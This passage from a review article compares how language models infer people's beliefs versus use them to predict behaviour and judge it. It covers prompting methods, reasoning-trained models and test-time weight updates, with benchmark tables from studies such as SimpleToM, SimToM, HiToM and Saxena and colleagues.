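The first two steps are correct, and the second includes the fact the model needs, that the neighbor sees only a toolbox. The model goes wrong in the third step, where it moves from what is in the toolbox to what the neighbor cares about without checking whether the neighbor knows about the snake. It then describes the neighbor as "knowing or suspecting" that the snake is there, which nothing in the story supports. By the fourth step it is working out what would be wise for someone who has read the story instead of predicting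 what the neighbor will do.

With the awareness prompt, GPT-4o described the snake and immediately added that the neighbor does not know about it. It reasoned that calling animal control would make sense if the neighbor knew, but that a neighbor who sees only somebody with a heavy toolbox would probably offer to help, and it chose that option. It also answered correctly when asked directly whether the neighbor was aware of the snake, so it could make the inference that the generic prompt had failed to bring out.

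A model's written explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. GPT-4o had picked animal control before it wrote any reasoning, so its four steps may partly be a justification of an answer it was already likely to give. This doesn't affect the comparison of scores, which uses only the final answer letters.

The failure was different in the spider-bite story, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged William's coworker correctly only with a reminder. With the awareness prompt alone, it considered whether the coworker knew about the infected bite. It said that a coworker who knew should suggest medical attention, and that one who didn't should at least allow that William might not want to play. It then faulted the coworker for assuming enthusiasm "regardless of awareness of the specific issue."

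So the model criticized the coworker for a smaller, unrelated fault rather than for ignoring an injury nobody had mentioned. It applied a standard that few people would apply to an ordinary invitation. This kind of error may help explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.8% on judgment with the awareness prompt, below the 84.1% it scored with a reminder and no written reasoning. GPT-4o scored much higher with the awareness prompt than with the reminder.

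### What the extra reasoning costs

A single-letter answer takes about two tokens. With the awareness prompt, GPT-4o produced an average of 230 tokens on behavior questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 289 and Llama 3.1 405B 298, which is 115 to 149 times as much output for a two-sentence story. A belief reminder requires an extra model run and a longer prompt, but only about four tokens of output in total.

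In predicting behavior, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.2 points higher with a bare reminder than with the awareness prompt, and adding written reasoning to the reminder brought no further gain. On judgment, however, adding written reasoning to the reminder raised GPT-4o's score by 52.5 points.

### Removing what the person does not know

Generic reasoning had an uneven record on theory-of-mind tests before the two-sentence stories. Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, argued that it fails because the model has to take a person's perspective and answer the question in one pass, with the whole story in view. Their method, SimToM, splits this into two prompts:

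1. Give the model the story and ask which events the person knows about.
2. Give the model only those events, and ask the question.

The design follows simulation theory, the view in philosophy and psychology that people understand others by imagining themselves in the same position. For Mary, the filtered story would include the can of chips and her walk to the cashier, but not the mold. Predicting that she will pay then requires no theory of mind, because the input to the model that answers contains nothing Mary doesn't know.

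Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM on ToMi and on BigToM, whose stories are more natural and cover more than moved objects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on false-belief questions, where guessing would score 50%. The two Llama models often declined to answer, which lowered their scores.

| Model | BigToM, direct | Step by step | SimToM | ToMi, direct | Step by step | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
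| Llama 2 7B | 47.5 | 31.5 | 70.5 | 28.3 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.3 | 52.3 | 61.8 | 39.3 | 16.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0 | 56.3 | 70.5 | 67.3 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 92.0 | 25.5 | 74.3 | 87.8 |

On ToMi, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score by 49 points but halved GPT-3.5's. SimToM did better than step-by-step reasoning in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was GPT-4 on BigToM, where it had little room to improve. GPT-4 had also written the BigToM stories.

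Further experiments with GPT-3.5 support the idea that hiding information helps. When Wilf and colleagues combined both steps into one prompt, so that the model still had the full story when it answered, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 58.8% on ToMi and from 70.5% to 50.8% on BigToM. When they kept two prompts but replaced the filtering with general reasoning, accuracy fell to 31.8% and 37.3%. When people did the filtering, GPT-3.5 scored 96% on both sets, so most of SimToM's remaining errors came from bad filtering rather than from the answering step.

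Half of the BigToM questions used to test SimToM are about what a person believes, and half are about what the person will do, which requires using the belief. The main results average the two. With SimToM, GPT-3.5 scored 70.5% over 200 belief and 200 action questions, so even if it got every belief question right, it must have answered at least 41% of the action questions correctly. Wilf and colleagues cite a score of 12.5% for GPT-3.5 on the action questions in the original BigToM study. If that baseline holds for their prompts, SimToM raised accuracy on action questions by at least 28 points. Wilf and colleagues did not test judgment questions.

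The method would need some changes for the two-sentence stories. The question about Mary lists "report the moldy chips" as an option, which would reintroduce the mold after the model had removed it from the story. Filtering also assumes that the text contains everything relevant and that the person knows only part of it. When Wilf and colleagues tried 30 questions based on real-world writing, the model often had to guess at a perspective that the text didn't contain. It sometimes guessed well, but in one case it invented a premise and built a detailed perspective on it.

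### Stating what the person does not know

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, criticized filtering more directly. They checked GPT-3.5's filtered stories for 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. In 18% of them, the model had kept an event the person didn't know about, and in 30% it had removed one the person did know about. In one story, Liam sees a radish in a crate and leaves before Owen moves it to a bottle. The model correctly deleted Owen's move, but it also deleted the sentence that said the radish was in the crate, and then answered that Liam would look in the bottle.

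Jeon and Lee's alternative keeps the whole story in the prompt and instructs the model to work out what the person knows and does not know, then think step by step. It resembles the awareness prompt for the two-sentence stories but focuses on the one person in the question. In the same 50 stories, the two kinds of error fell to 2% and 6%. On BigToM's false-belief questions, GPT-3.5 scored 56.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 70.4% with SimToM and 86.0% with Jeon and Lee's prompt. GPT-4o scored 90.2%, 91.5% and 96.5%, respectively.

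Adding step-by-step reasoning to SimToM brought GPT-3.5 only to 74.2%, so reasoning itself doesn't explain the difference. Showing the model the full story doesn't have to be a problem either, provided the model writes down which parts the person has missed. SimToM's one-prompt version may have done so badly because it had the model list only what the person knew.

In half of BigToM's questions, the person knows the relevant fact, so the benchmark can show whether a prompt that focuses on ignorance makes a model call everyone ignorant. Jeon and Lee's averages imply that GPT-3.5 answered about 92% of these questions correctly without their prompt and about 91% with it, while GPT-4o's accuracy rose from about 96% to 98%. This doesn't prove that the awareness prompt of Gu and colleagues is equally harmless, but it makes it less likely that its gains come merely from a bias towards "unaware".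 As in the SimToM study, the BigToM scores combine questions about beliefs with questions about actions, and the tests did not cover judgment.

### Choosing the model's first words

Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, tried a simpler intervention that also works when a story has no changing events to filter. In their method, Shoes-of-Others prefilling, the tester begins the model's answer with "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes," replacing "Sally" with the name of whoever the question is about, and the model continues from there. A model may ignore an instruction or merely acknowledge it, but this sentence is already part of its answer.

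They tested the method on ToMATO, a set of conversations, and ToMBench, a set of short narratives. Each question has four options and is about a belief, intention, desire, emotion or piece of knowledge. The table compares the method's average accuracy on questions about one person's mental state with the accuracy from prefilling "Let's think step-by-step."

| Model and test | No help | Step-by-step opening | Shoes-of-Others opening |
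|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ToMATO | 65.5 | 65.1 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, ToMATO | 54.9 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, ToMATO | 81.4 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Mistral 7B, ToMBench | 49.3 | 48.1 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, ToMBench | 49.2 | 54.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, ToMBench | 66.0 | 61.3 | 68.0 |

The gains from the shoes opening were consistent but mostly small, and only Llama 3 8B improved by more than three points. The step-by-step opening lowered the other two models' scores on both tests. When the shoes sentence was given as an instruction instead of an opening, Llama 3 8B did worse than with no help, scoring 51.6% on ToMATO and 46.0% on ToMBench. When Shinoda and colleagues replaced the name in the opening with "others," making it "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes," the same model's score fell from 62.8% to 29.4% on ToMATO and from 63.2% to 43.0% on ToMBench. Guessing would score 25%, so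 at 29.4% the model may have been failing to give usable answers rather than reasoning badly about people.

Longer reasoning does not explain the gains from the Shoes-of-Others opening. Llama 3 8B wrote slightly more with it than with the step-by-step opening on ToMATO (173 tokens against 168) and slightly less on ToMBench (125 against 135). Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the Shoes-of-Others opening leads to reasoning that matches the model's final answer more faithfully. Their evidence is weak, because GPT-4o mini, which they used to compare pairs of explanations, rated most pairs as ties. For Llama 3 70B on ToMBench, it chose the step-by-step explanations more often, even though the step-by-step opening produced lower accuracy.

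Shinoda and colleagues tested only mental-state questions, not behavior or judgment questions. Most methods for improving theory of mind also focus on questions about beliefs, according to the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Gains on such questions cannot show that a model has become better at using what it infers. If an opening line raised accuracy on mental-state questions but not on behavior and judgment questions, the gap between inferring and using beliefs would grow.

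## Models trained to reason before answering

All the methods so far depend on a prompt that brings out the right reasoning. Since September 2024, AI companies have released reasoning-trained models, which write a long chain of reasoning before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. If reasoning closes the gap between inferring a belief and using it, these models should show a smaller gap with no special prompt. Two of them clearly do, but most score about as well as an ordinary model told to think step by step.

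### How training produces long reasoning

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, trace these models to a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It starts from a language model that already writes fluent text and repeats four steps:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a math problem with a known solution or a coding task with tests.
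2. Have the model write several attempts, each with its own reasoning and final answer.
3. Reward the attempts whose final answer passes the check.
4. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write text like that in the rewarded attempts.

The check covers only the final answer, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. Attempts that break a problem into parts, test a result or abandon a failing approach tend to be right more often, so training makes these habits more common, and the reasoning tends to get longer. The word "wait" often marks the point where a model stops to check itself or tries something else.

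Most of the training problems come from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Learning to double-check algebra doesn't necessarily teach a model to track what a person in a story can see. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* that a long chain of reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct first impression. Each step in a calculation can confirm or correct the one before, but a guess about what somebody thinks rarely allows such a check.

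### Scores on the two-sentence stories

The table gives the percentage of questions each reasoning-trained model in *SimpleToM* answered correctly with no reminder or special prompt. All the models are from OpenAI except DeepSeek-R1, which is from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Model | Version from | Mental state | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 87.8 | 44.8 | 27.0 |
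| o1-preview | September 2024 | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| o1, high effort | December 2024 | 98.7 | 60.2 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 85.4 | 66.8 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4.5 preview, a large model without reasoning training, scored 67.8% on behavior and 26.7% on judgment. Every reasoning-trained model except o1-mini did clearly better on judgment, but only DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview scored above the 50% expected from guessing. The others called sensible behavior unreasonable more often than not.

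On behavior, only DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview beat GPT-4.5 preview. o3-mini and GPT-5 scored too close to GPT-4.5 preview to call a difference, and o1 scored 9 points lower. GPT-5's gap was 34.1 points on behavior and 58.5 points on judgment. So in at least a third of the stories, GPT-5 answered that the person was unaware of the hidden fact but predicted that the person would act as if they knew it.

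GPT-5 does not have this difficulty on a more traditional test. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had OpenAI models assign probabilities to the containers in a false-belief story. At low, medium and high effort, GPT-5 gave almost 100% to the container that matched the character's false belief and 0% to the object's true location. Its errors on the two-sentence stories are therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to set aside facts that a character doesn't know.

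No later model beat o1-preview's average over all three questions. GPT-5 appeared eleven months after o1-preview and scored almost 20 points lower on both applied questions. DeepSeek-R1 beat o1-preview by 6.3 points on judgment but trailed it by 10.3 on behavior. The finished o1 scored 25 points below o1-preview on behavior and 27 below it on judgment. The reason is unknown, but too little reasoning is an unlikely explanation, because setting o1 to high effort added only 1.4 points on behavior and 0.8 on judgment, both within the margin of error.

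These scores are less surprising when compared with those of ordinary models given a generic prompt to think step by step. With that prompt, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 57% to 77% on behavior and 35% to 39% on judgment. The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and GPT-5 scored 59% to 67% on behavior and 33% to 41% on judgment. At least on these stories, the reasoning models apparently reason much as ordinary models do with a generic prompt, working through the situation without reliably considering what the person in it knows.

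More specific prompts helped far more. GPT-4o, which is older than every model in the table, scored 93.5% on behavior and 94.7% on judgment with the awareness prompt and a belief reminder. Even with the awareness prompt alone, it did slightly better than o1-preview on behavior and used less than half as many tokens as o1-preview, which averaged 536 per behavior question. The comparison favors GPT-4o, because its prompt told it what to look for. Gu and colleagues did not try their prompts on the reasoning-trained models, so the awareness prompt might have helped GPT-5 just as much.

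These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning training. GPT-4.5 preview and o1 differ in size, training data and probably much else, and the study has no pair of models that differ only in whether they received this training. We therefore can't calculate the share of the gap closed, which requires a score for the same model before the training. o1-preview and o1 also differ by 25 points on behavior, so two reasoning-trained models from one company can differ more from each other than either does from a model without the training.

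Some evidence suggests that the training does little for judgment if the model can't write out its reasoning before answering. Saxena and colleagues, who scored answer probabilities instead of written answers, tested GPT-oss-20B, a small reasoning-trained model from OpenAI. It got only 3.1% of the judgments right. Its average over the three kinds of question was 57.6%, so its behavior score must have been at least 69.7%. This is a single small model, but it scored lower on judgment than any model in the original study.

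### Turning reasoning on and off

Gong and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison, although they did not use the two-sentence stories. They tested nine models, including two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family that can run with reasoning on or off. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are also a fairly close match, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. GPT-4o is a less close match for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

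They used ToMATO, ToMBench and HiToM. The first two are the sets of conversations and short narratives that Shinoda and colleagues used for their Shoes-of-Others opening. HiToM contains stories about people who move an object and leave the room one after another, with questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with reasoning.

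| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

Reasoning models scored higher in all five comparisons on ToMBench, lower in all five on ToMATO, and lower in three of five on HiToM. Some differences are tiny, such as o3's half-point loss on ToMATO. Gong and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have no consistent advantage in theory of mind.

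These results are mainly about inferring mental states, not using them. Every HiToM question asks where an object is or where somebody thinks it is, and ToMATO contains only mental-state questions. ToMBench also includes questions about behavior. Chung and colleagues classed 152 of the 730 ToMBench questions in their study as requiring a model to predict, choose or judge behavior. Gong and colleagues report ToMBench scores by type of mental state, so their results don't show whether reasoning helped with the behavior questions.

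The HiToM average also hides a difference that matters for everyday stories. An order-0 question asks where the object really is. An order-1 question asks where Sophia thinks it is. An order-2 question asks where Jacob thinks Sophia thinks it is, and so on up to order 4.

| Order | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
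| 0 | 97.9 | 98.8 | 84.6 | 85.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 65.0 | 76.2 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 52.9 | 42.1 | 54.6 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 37.9 | 24.6 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| 4 | 60.8 | 19.6 | 36.7 | 20.8 | 40.4 | 44.6 |

On order-1 questions, the reasoning model did better in all five comparisons. For example, o3 scored 91.2% and o4-mini 73.1%, compared with 69.2% for GPT-4o. The reasoning models' losses came entirely from questions about beliefs about beliefs. A model needs only an order-1 belief to predict that Mary will pay for the moldy chips, so the HiToM results are no reason to expect reasoning to hurt on the two-sentence stories.

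Reasoning also changed which questions a model got right. Of the 240 order-4 questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without. Choosing the better mode for each question would give a score of 61%, compared with 45% for always reasoning. Gong and colleagues argue from this that models should adapt the amount of reasoning to the question, but they don't offer a reliable way to tell in advance which mode a question needs.

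### Long reasoning or unfinished answers?

DeepSeek-R1's longest responses on HiToM were usually wrong. Its errors peaked at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, while its correct answers were mostly much shorter. Gong and colleagues interpret this as a collapse in which prolonged reasoning leads the model to wrong answers.

A simpler explanation may be that long responses were cut off before they gave an answer. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model's settings allowed it. At roughly four characters per token of English text, that is about 8,200 characters or slightly more, which is where the errors cluster. A response cut off this way would count as wrong, and because the analysis sorts responses only into correct and incorrect, it does not separate unfinished answers from mistaken ones.

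Their other experiments fit this explanation well. In one, they stopped a model's reasoning after a set number of tokens and made it answer. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B's score on HiToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, far above the 55.8% it scored with reasoning off. Its reasoning was evidently useful as long as it ended in an answer. For Qwen3-32B, the best limit on HiToM was 2,000 tokens, only 48 below the general cap. This limit could hardly have helped by shortening the reasoning, but it would have ensured that the model gave an answer.

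When the model is about to write "wait" for the third time, a second method, Slow-to-Fast, inserts a sentence that makes it answer instead. On HiToM, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 48.1% to 55.7%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, rose from 57.1% to 70.1%, while Qwen3-32B's score barely changed. On ToMBench, the method made almost no difference for four of the five models tested and lowered the fifth's score by 2.9 points. Like a token limit, Slow-to-Fast both shortens the reasoning and makes an answer more likely, so we can't tell from its gains which effect matters.

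The study's best-known result concerns effort, a setting that controls how much hidden reasoning OpenAI's models do. On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort to 69.3% at the highest. On ToMATO and ToMBench, effort made almost no difference. The 2,048-token cap could explain this pattern. If it applied to o3's hidden reasoning, higher effort would have produced more unfinished answers on HiToM, where the stories are complicated, and few on the other two tests. Overthinking may still have lowered accuracy, but a rerun with a much higher cap would be needed to tell.

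Unfinished answers don't fully explain the lower scores. On ToMATO, right and wrong answers differed much less in length, yet all five reasoning models scored lower. Limiting Qwen3-32B to 1,000 tokens of reasoning raised its ToMATO score from 71.4% to 72.8%, still no better than the 73.2% it scored with reasoning off. So reasoning seems not to have helped in these conversations, even when the model finished.

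Gong and colleagues also found that a moderate amount of reasoning helped models without reasoning training. A step-by-step prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's HiToM score from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 52.5% to 64.7%. It is unclear why these starting scores are lower than the 69.4% and 58.6% in the main comparison. Relative to those higher scores, the gains are only 2.9 and 6.1 points.

### Working backwards from the options

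HiToM normally lists 15 possible locations after each question. Gong and colleagues removed the list, so the models had to name the location themselves. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning on, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with reasoning off.

Gong and colleagues read some of the failed responses and found that the models looked for reasons to accept each option instead of following the story. They call this an option-matching shortcut. Without options, the same model traced the object's movements in order. The accuracy gain from removing the options supports the idea that options disrupt reasoning. But going through 15 options takes a lot of text, so, as with the results on length, accuracy may also have risen because more responses could finish.

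To avoid the shortcut, Think-to-Match has models finish reasoning before they see the answer options. It improved scores on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, whose questions are more open. For instance, a model asked why one girl smiles at another can arrive at a sensible explanation that isn't listed and then has to pick an option that doesn't match.

The behavior questions in the two-sentence stories could have a similar problem. If a model starts from the options and looks for support in Mary's story, it will find some in the first sentence for the wrong option, that she reports the moldy chips. Gong and colleagues did not test such questions, and removing the options from them would make the answers harder to score.

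### Altered versions of familiar tests

De Haan and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion with a different kind of test. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to familiar false-belief stories could make an earlier GPT model fail. Models trained later may have seen his examples, so de Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new questions on the same principles. They gave the questions to GPT-5 at high effort, DeepSeek-R1, xAI's Grok 3 mini, and Anthropic's Claude with and without its thinking mode. A model earned one point for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and half a point if its reasoning came close or if it corrected itself when asked to explain.

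| Model | Points out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude, thinking on | 10 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 |
| Claude, thinking off | 7 |

The two Claude results are the most informative, since they come from the same model. The three-point difference comes from six questions on which Claude got full marks with thinking on and half marks with it off. In one of the altered stories, Jake puts toys in a box, labels it himself and then reads the label, "nike shoes". Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When asked why, it noted that Jake had just packed the toys and written the label, and changed its answer. So even with thinking off, Claude could find the right answer, but not always on the first try.

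De Haan and colleagues therefore describe the benefit of reasoning as robustness rather than a new form of theory of mind. By robustness they mean that a model more reliably gives answers it was already able to give. Six half-points are little evidence for that claim, and their other tests were too easy to add much. Every model got full marks on the first-order Sally-Anne stories, and Claude also got full marks on the second-order ones, with or without thinking. On the Strange Stories, which ask why a character lied, joked or was sarcastic, most scores were perfect, and Claude made about as many mistakes with thinking on as with it off. The clearest difference was on long stories with nested beliefs and factual details, where Claude scored 100% with thinking on and 92% with it off.

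No model solved the two questions about an object placed *on* something instead of *in* it, and long reasoning didn't help. Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is away. When Adu comes back, he can see the flower, so he should go straight to the suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude identified the story as a classic false-belief test and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change from *in* to *on* is trivial only to somebody who can picture the scene. The models may also have recognized a familiar plot and stopped checking the details.

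Most of these tests again measure how well models infer mental states. Some questions require predicting where a person will look or how the person will feel, which involves using a belief, but none is paired with a separate question about mental states in the same story. The tests therefore can't show whether reasoning narrows the gap between inferring beliefs and using them.

### More effort and people who do know

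In Adu's story, the models wrongly assume that he is ignorant, which is the opposite of their errors in the two-sentence stories. Benchmark results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues (2025), which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, suggest that reasoning can make this error more common. The table gives scores on a reworded version of ToMi. False-belief questions are about a person who missed the object's last move, while true-belief questions are about a person who knows where the object is.

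| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false beliefs and fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true ones, leaving its average unchanged. It became more inclined to answer as if nobody knew, rather than better at telling who did. However, o1 improved on true beliefs with more effort and lost almost nothing on false ones.

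This matters for the two-sentence stories, which don't penalize a habit of assuming ignorance. The model with the highest behavior score on those stories, o1-preview (84.1%), got every false-belief question right in the reworded ToMi but only 36% of the true-belief questions. Its behavior score may therefore overstate how well it distinguishes people who know from people who don't. The habit can't fully explain its lead, though, because o1 had almost the same results on ToMi and still scored 25 points lower on behavior.

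The same collection of results includes one set with questions about actions, a corrected version of BigToM. GPT-4o scored 98.0% and the reasoning-trained models from OpenAI and DeepSeek scored 95.2% to 99.2%, so the set was too easy for reasoning to make a visible difference. Reasoning helped most on FANToM, which has questions about what people know and believe after missing part of a conversation. A model gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. GPT-4o did this for 11.1% of conversations, DeepSeek-R1 for 37.9% and o1-preview for 44.4%, but o3-mini for no more than 1.9% at any level of effort. This scoring rewards consistency, so the gains fit the view that reasoning makes models more reliable, at least for the models that improved.

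### Models released after GPT-5

GPT-5's scores come from an August 2025 version of the model and shouldn't be taken to represent current systems. Results that separate inferring beliefs from using them are hard to find for newer models. In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues still listed the size of the gap in frontier models as an open question.

Chung and colleagues included two newer models in their October 2026 study. On 891 questions from the two-sentence stories, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 49.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 67.0%. Those figures combine mental-state, behavior and judgment questions. If the three kinds were equally common, Luna could have reached its score by correctly answering nearly all the mental-state questions and about a quarter of the others, but many other combinations would give the same average.

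The conditions also gave the models little chance to reason. Luna ran at low effort, and most of the other models, apparently including DeepSeek's, could write at most 32 tokens. The scores also aren't comparable with earlier ones. The same version of GPT-3.5 averaged 24.4% in the study by Gu and colleagues and 55.2% in this one, which put it ahead of Luna. That 30-point difference must come from the selection of questions, the prompts or the scoring. Luna's low score is therefore weak evidence about the model and doesn't show what it could do with more reasoning.

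In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, the models predicted the opponent's next action on an escalation scale where strategic nuclear war counts as 1,000 points. Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149, and GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression. This task tests behavior prediction in a much richer setting than a supermarket, but the models could rely on many turns of the opponent's past behavior. If a leader has escalated five times, it is fairly easy to predict what they will do next without considering what they know.

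## Answered examples and further training

Reasoning training uses mostly mathematics and programming problems. A more direct approach is to give a model theory-of-mind questions with their correct answers, either as solved examples in the prompt or as training data. Saxena and colleagues compared these two methods using the same answers. Other researchers have trained models on hundreds or thousands of such questions and tested them on unfamiliar ones.

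### The same answers, used in two ways

Saxena and colleagues began with two explanations for the gap between inferring and using beliefs. The capacity-limitation hypothesis is that a model lacks some of the reasoning needed to predict a person's behavior from their mental state. The latent-competence hypothesis is that the model has the relevant social knowledge but doesn't apply it consistently with ordinary prompts.

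They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-oss-20B with reminders and other prompts, with solved examples, and after brief training on those same examples. For the two-sentence stories, the example was always one answered behavior question from the same family of scenarios, even when the new question was about a mental state or a judgment.

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output. The update method, Belief-State Test-Time Training, changes a few of them for a single question:

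1. Attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the last quarter of the model's layers. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the adapter has no effect at first.
2. Give the model the answered example and calculate a loss, which is high if the model finds the correct answer unlikely.
3. Change the adapter slightly to lower the loss. Do this three times.
4. Give the adapted model the new question and take the option it finds most probable.
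5. Reset the adapter, so that nothing carries over to the next question.

The loss compares the candidate answers. Let s₁ to s_C be the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the texts of the C options, and let s* be the one for the correct option:

answer loss = −log [ exp(s*) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_C)) ]

The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct option's share of the probability assigned to all the options. If a model gave the correct option a probability of 2% and the wrong one 6%, the correct option's share would be 25% and the loss would be 1.39. If the two probabilities were equal, the loss would be 0.69. With several examples, the method averages their losses.

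For comparison, Saxena and colleagues ran the same update with the loss that language models ordinarily train on. If the example's story has T tokens to predict:

next-token loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

The next-token loss measures how poorly the model predicts each token of the story from the text before it. It leaves out the answer, so any benefit from training with it would have to come from exposure to similar text. Training with this loss hardly helped. Average scores on the two-sentence stories changed by −0.7 to +0.2 points, whereas they rose by 1.3 to 2.7 points with the answer loss.

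### Results on the two-sentence stories

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Without help, Qwen scored 83.4% on the mental-state questions, Llama 99.4% and GPT-oss 100%.

| Help | Qwen, behavior | Qwen, judgment | Llama, behavior | Llama, judgment | GPT-oss, behavior | GPT-oss, judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 74.0 | 28.9 | 26.2 | 69.6 | 3.1 |
| Belief reminder | 62.0 | 85.4 | 63.2 | 34.0 | 74.8 | 17.6 |
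| Solved example | 60.5 | 45.4 | 66.0 | 14.0 | 73.4 | 26.8 |
| Weight update | 55.0 | 74.5 | 37.1 | 26.4 | 71.4 | 5.3 |
| Reminder and update | 66.4 | 86.4 | 69.7 | 33.7 | 77.3 | 18.7 |

For Llama's behavior predictions, the reminder closed 49% of the gap, the solved example 53%, the reminder and update together 58%, and the update alone 12%. The same answered question therefore closed more than four times as much of the gap when it was in the prompt as when it was used to update the weights.

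The solved example lowered Llama's judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0% and Qwen's from 74.0% to 45.4%, but raised GPT-oss's from 3.1% to 26.8%. The reason is unclear. A solved behavior question contains no judgment for a model to imitate, which could explain a lack of improvement but not large changes in opposite directions. Even after improving, GPT-oss scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

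Adding the update to a reminder raised Qwen's average over all three kinds of question by 5.5 points, the largest such gain. About two thirds of the gain came from the mental-state questions, where Qwen's score rose from 83.6% to 94.7%. Most of the benefit was therefore in recognizing what people know, although a bias towards answering that people are unaware could have had the same effect.

The study also tested a step-by-step prompt, which raised Llama's judgment score to 38.3% and lowered Qwen's behavior score to 46.6%. But the answer options came immediately after the instruction, apparently leaving no room for written reasoning, so these results are weak evidence about chain-of-thought prompting as other researchers use it.

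Saxena and colleagues then used a solved example from a different family of scenarios. GPT-oss again scored 73.4% on behavior, and its judgment score rose to 42.2%, from 26.8% with an example from the same family. Llama's average was 57.4%, still above the 51.5% it scored without help, while Qwen's fell from 69.4% to 59.5%. GPT-oss evidently didn't need a closely related example, but the example may have biased it toward certain answers, as Saxena and colleagues acknowledge.

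### Examples that give away part of the answer

Saxena and colleagues repeated the comparison on HiToM, OpenToM and DynToM, with up to four answered questions per new question. The answered questions normally came from the same story as the new question, but in a separate run they came from other stories.

| Model and test | No help | Examples from same story | Examples from other stories | Weight update, same story |
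|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HiToM | 41.4 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 54.4 |
| Qwen, HiToM | 40.7 | 60.6 | 48.2 | 40.7 |
| GPT-oss, HiToM | 32.6 | 39.5 | 29.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama, OpenToM | 42.5 | 56.4 | 48.5 | 43.1 |
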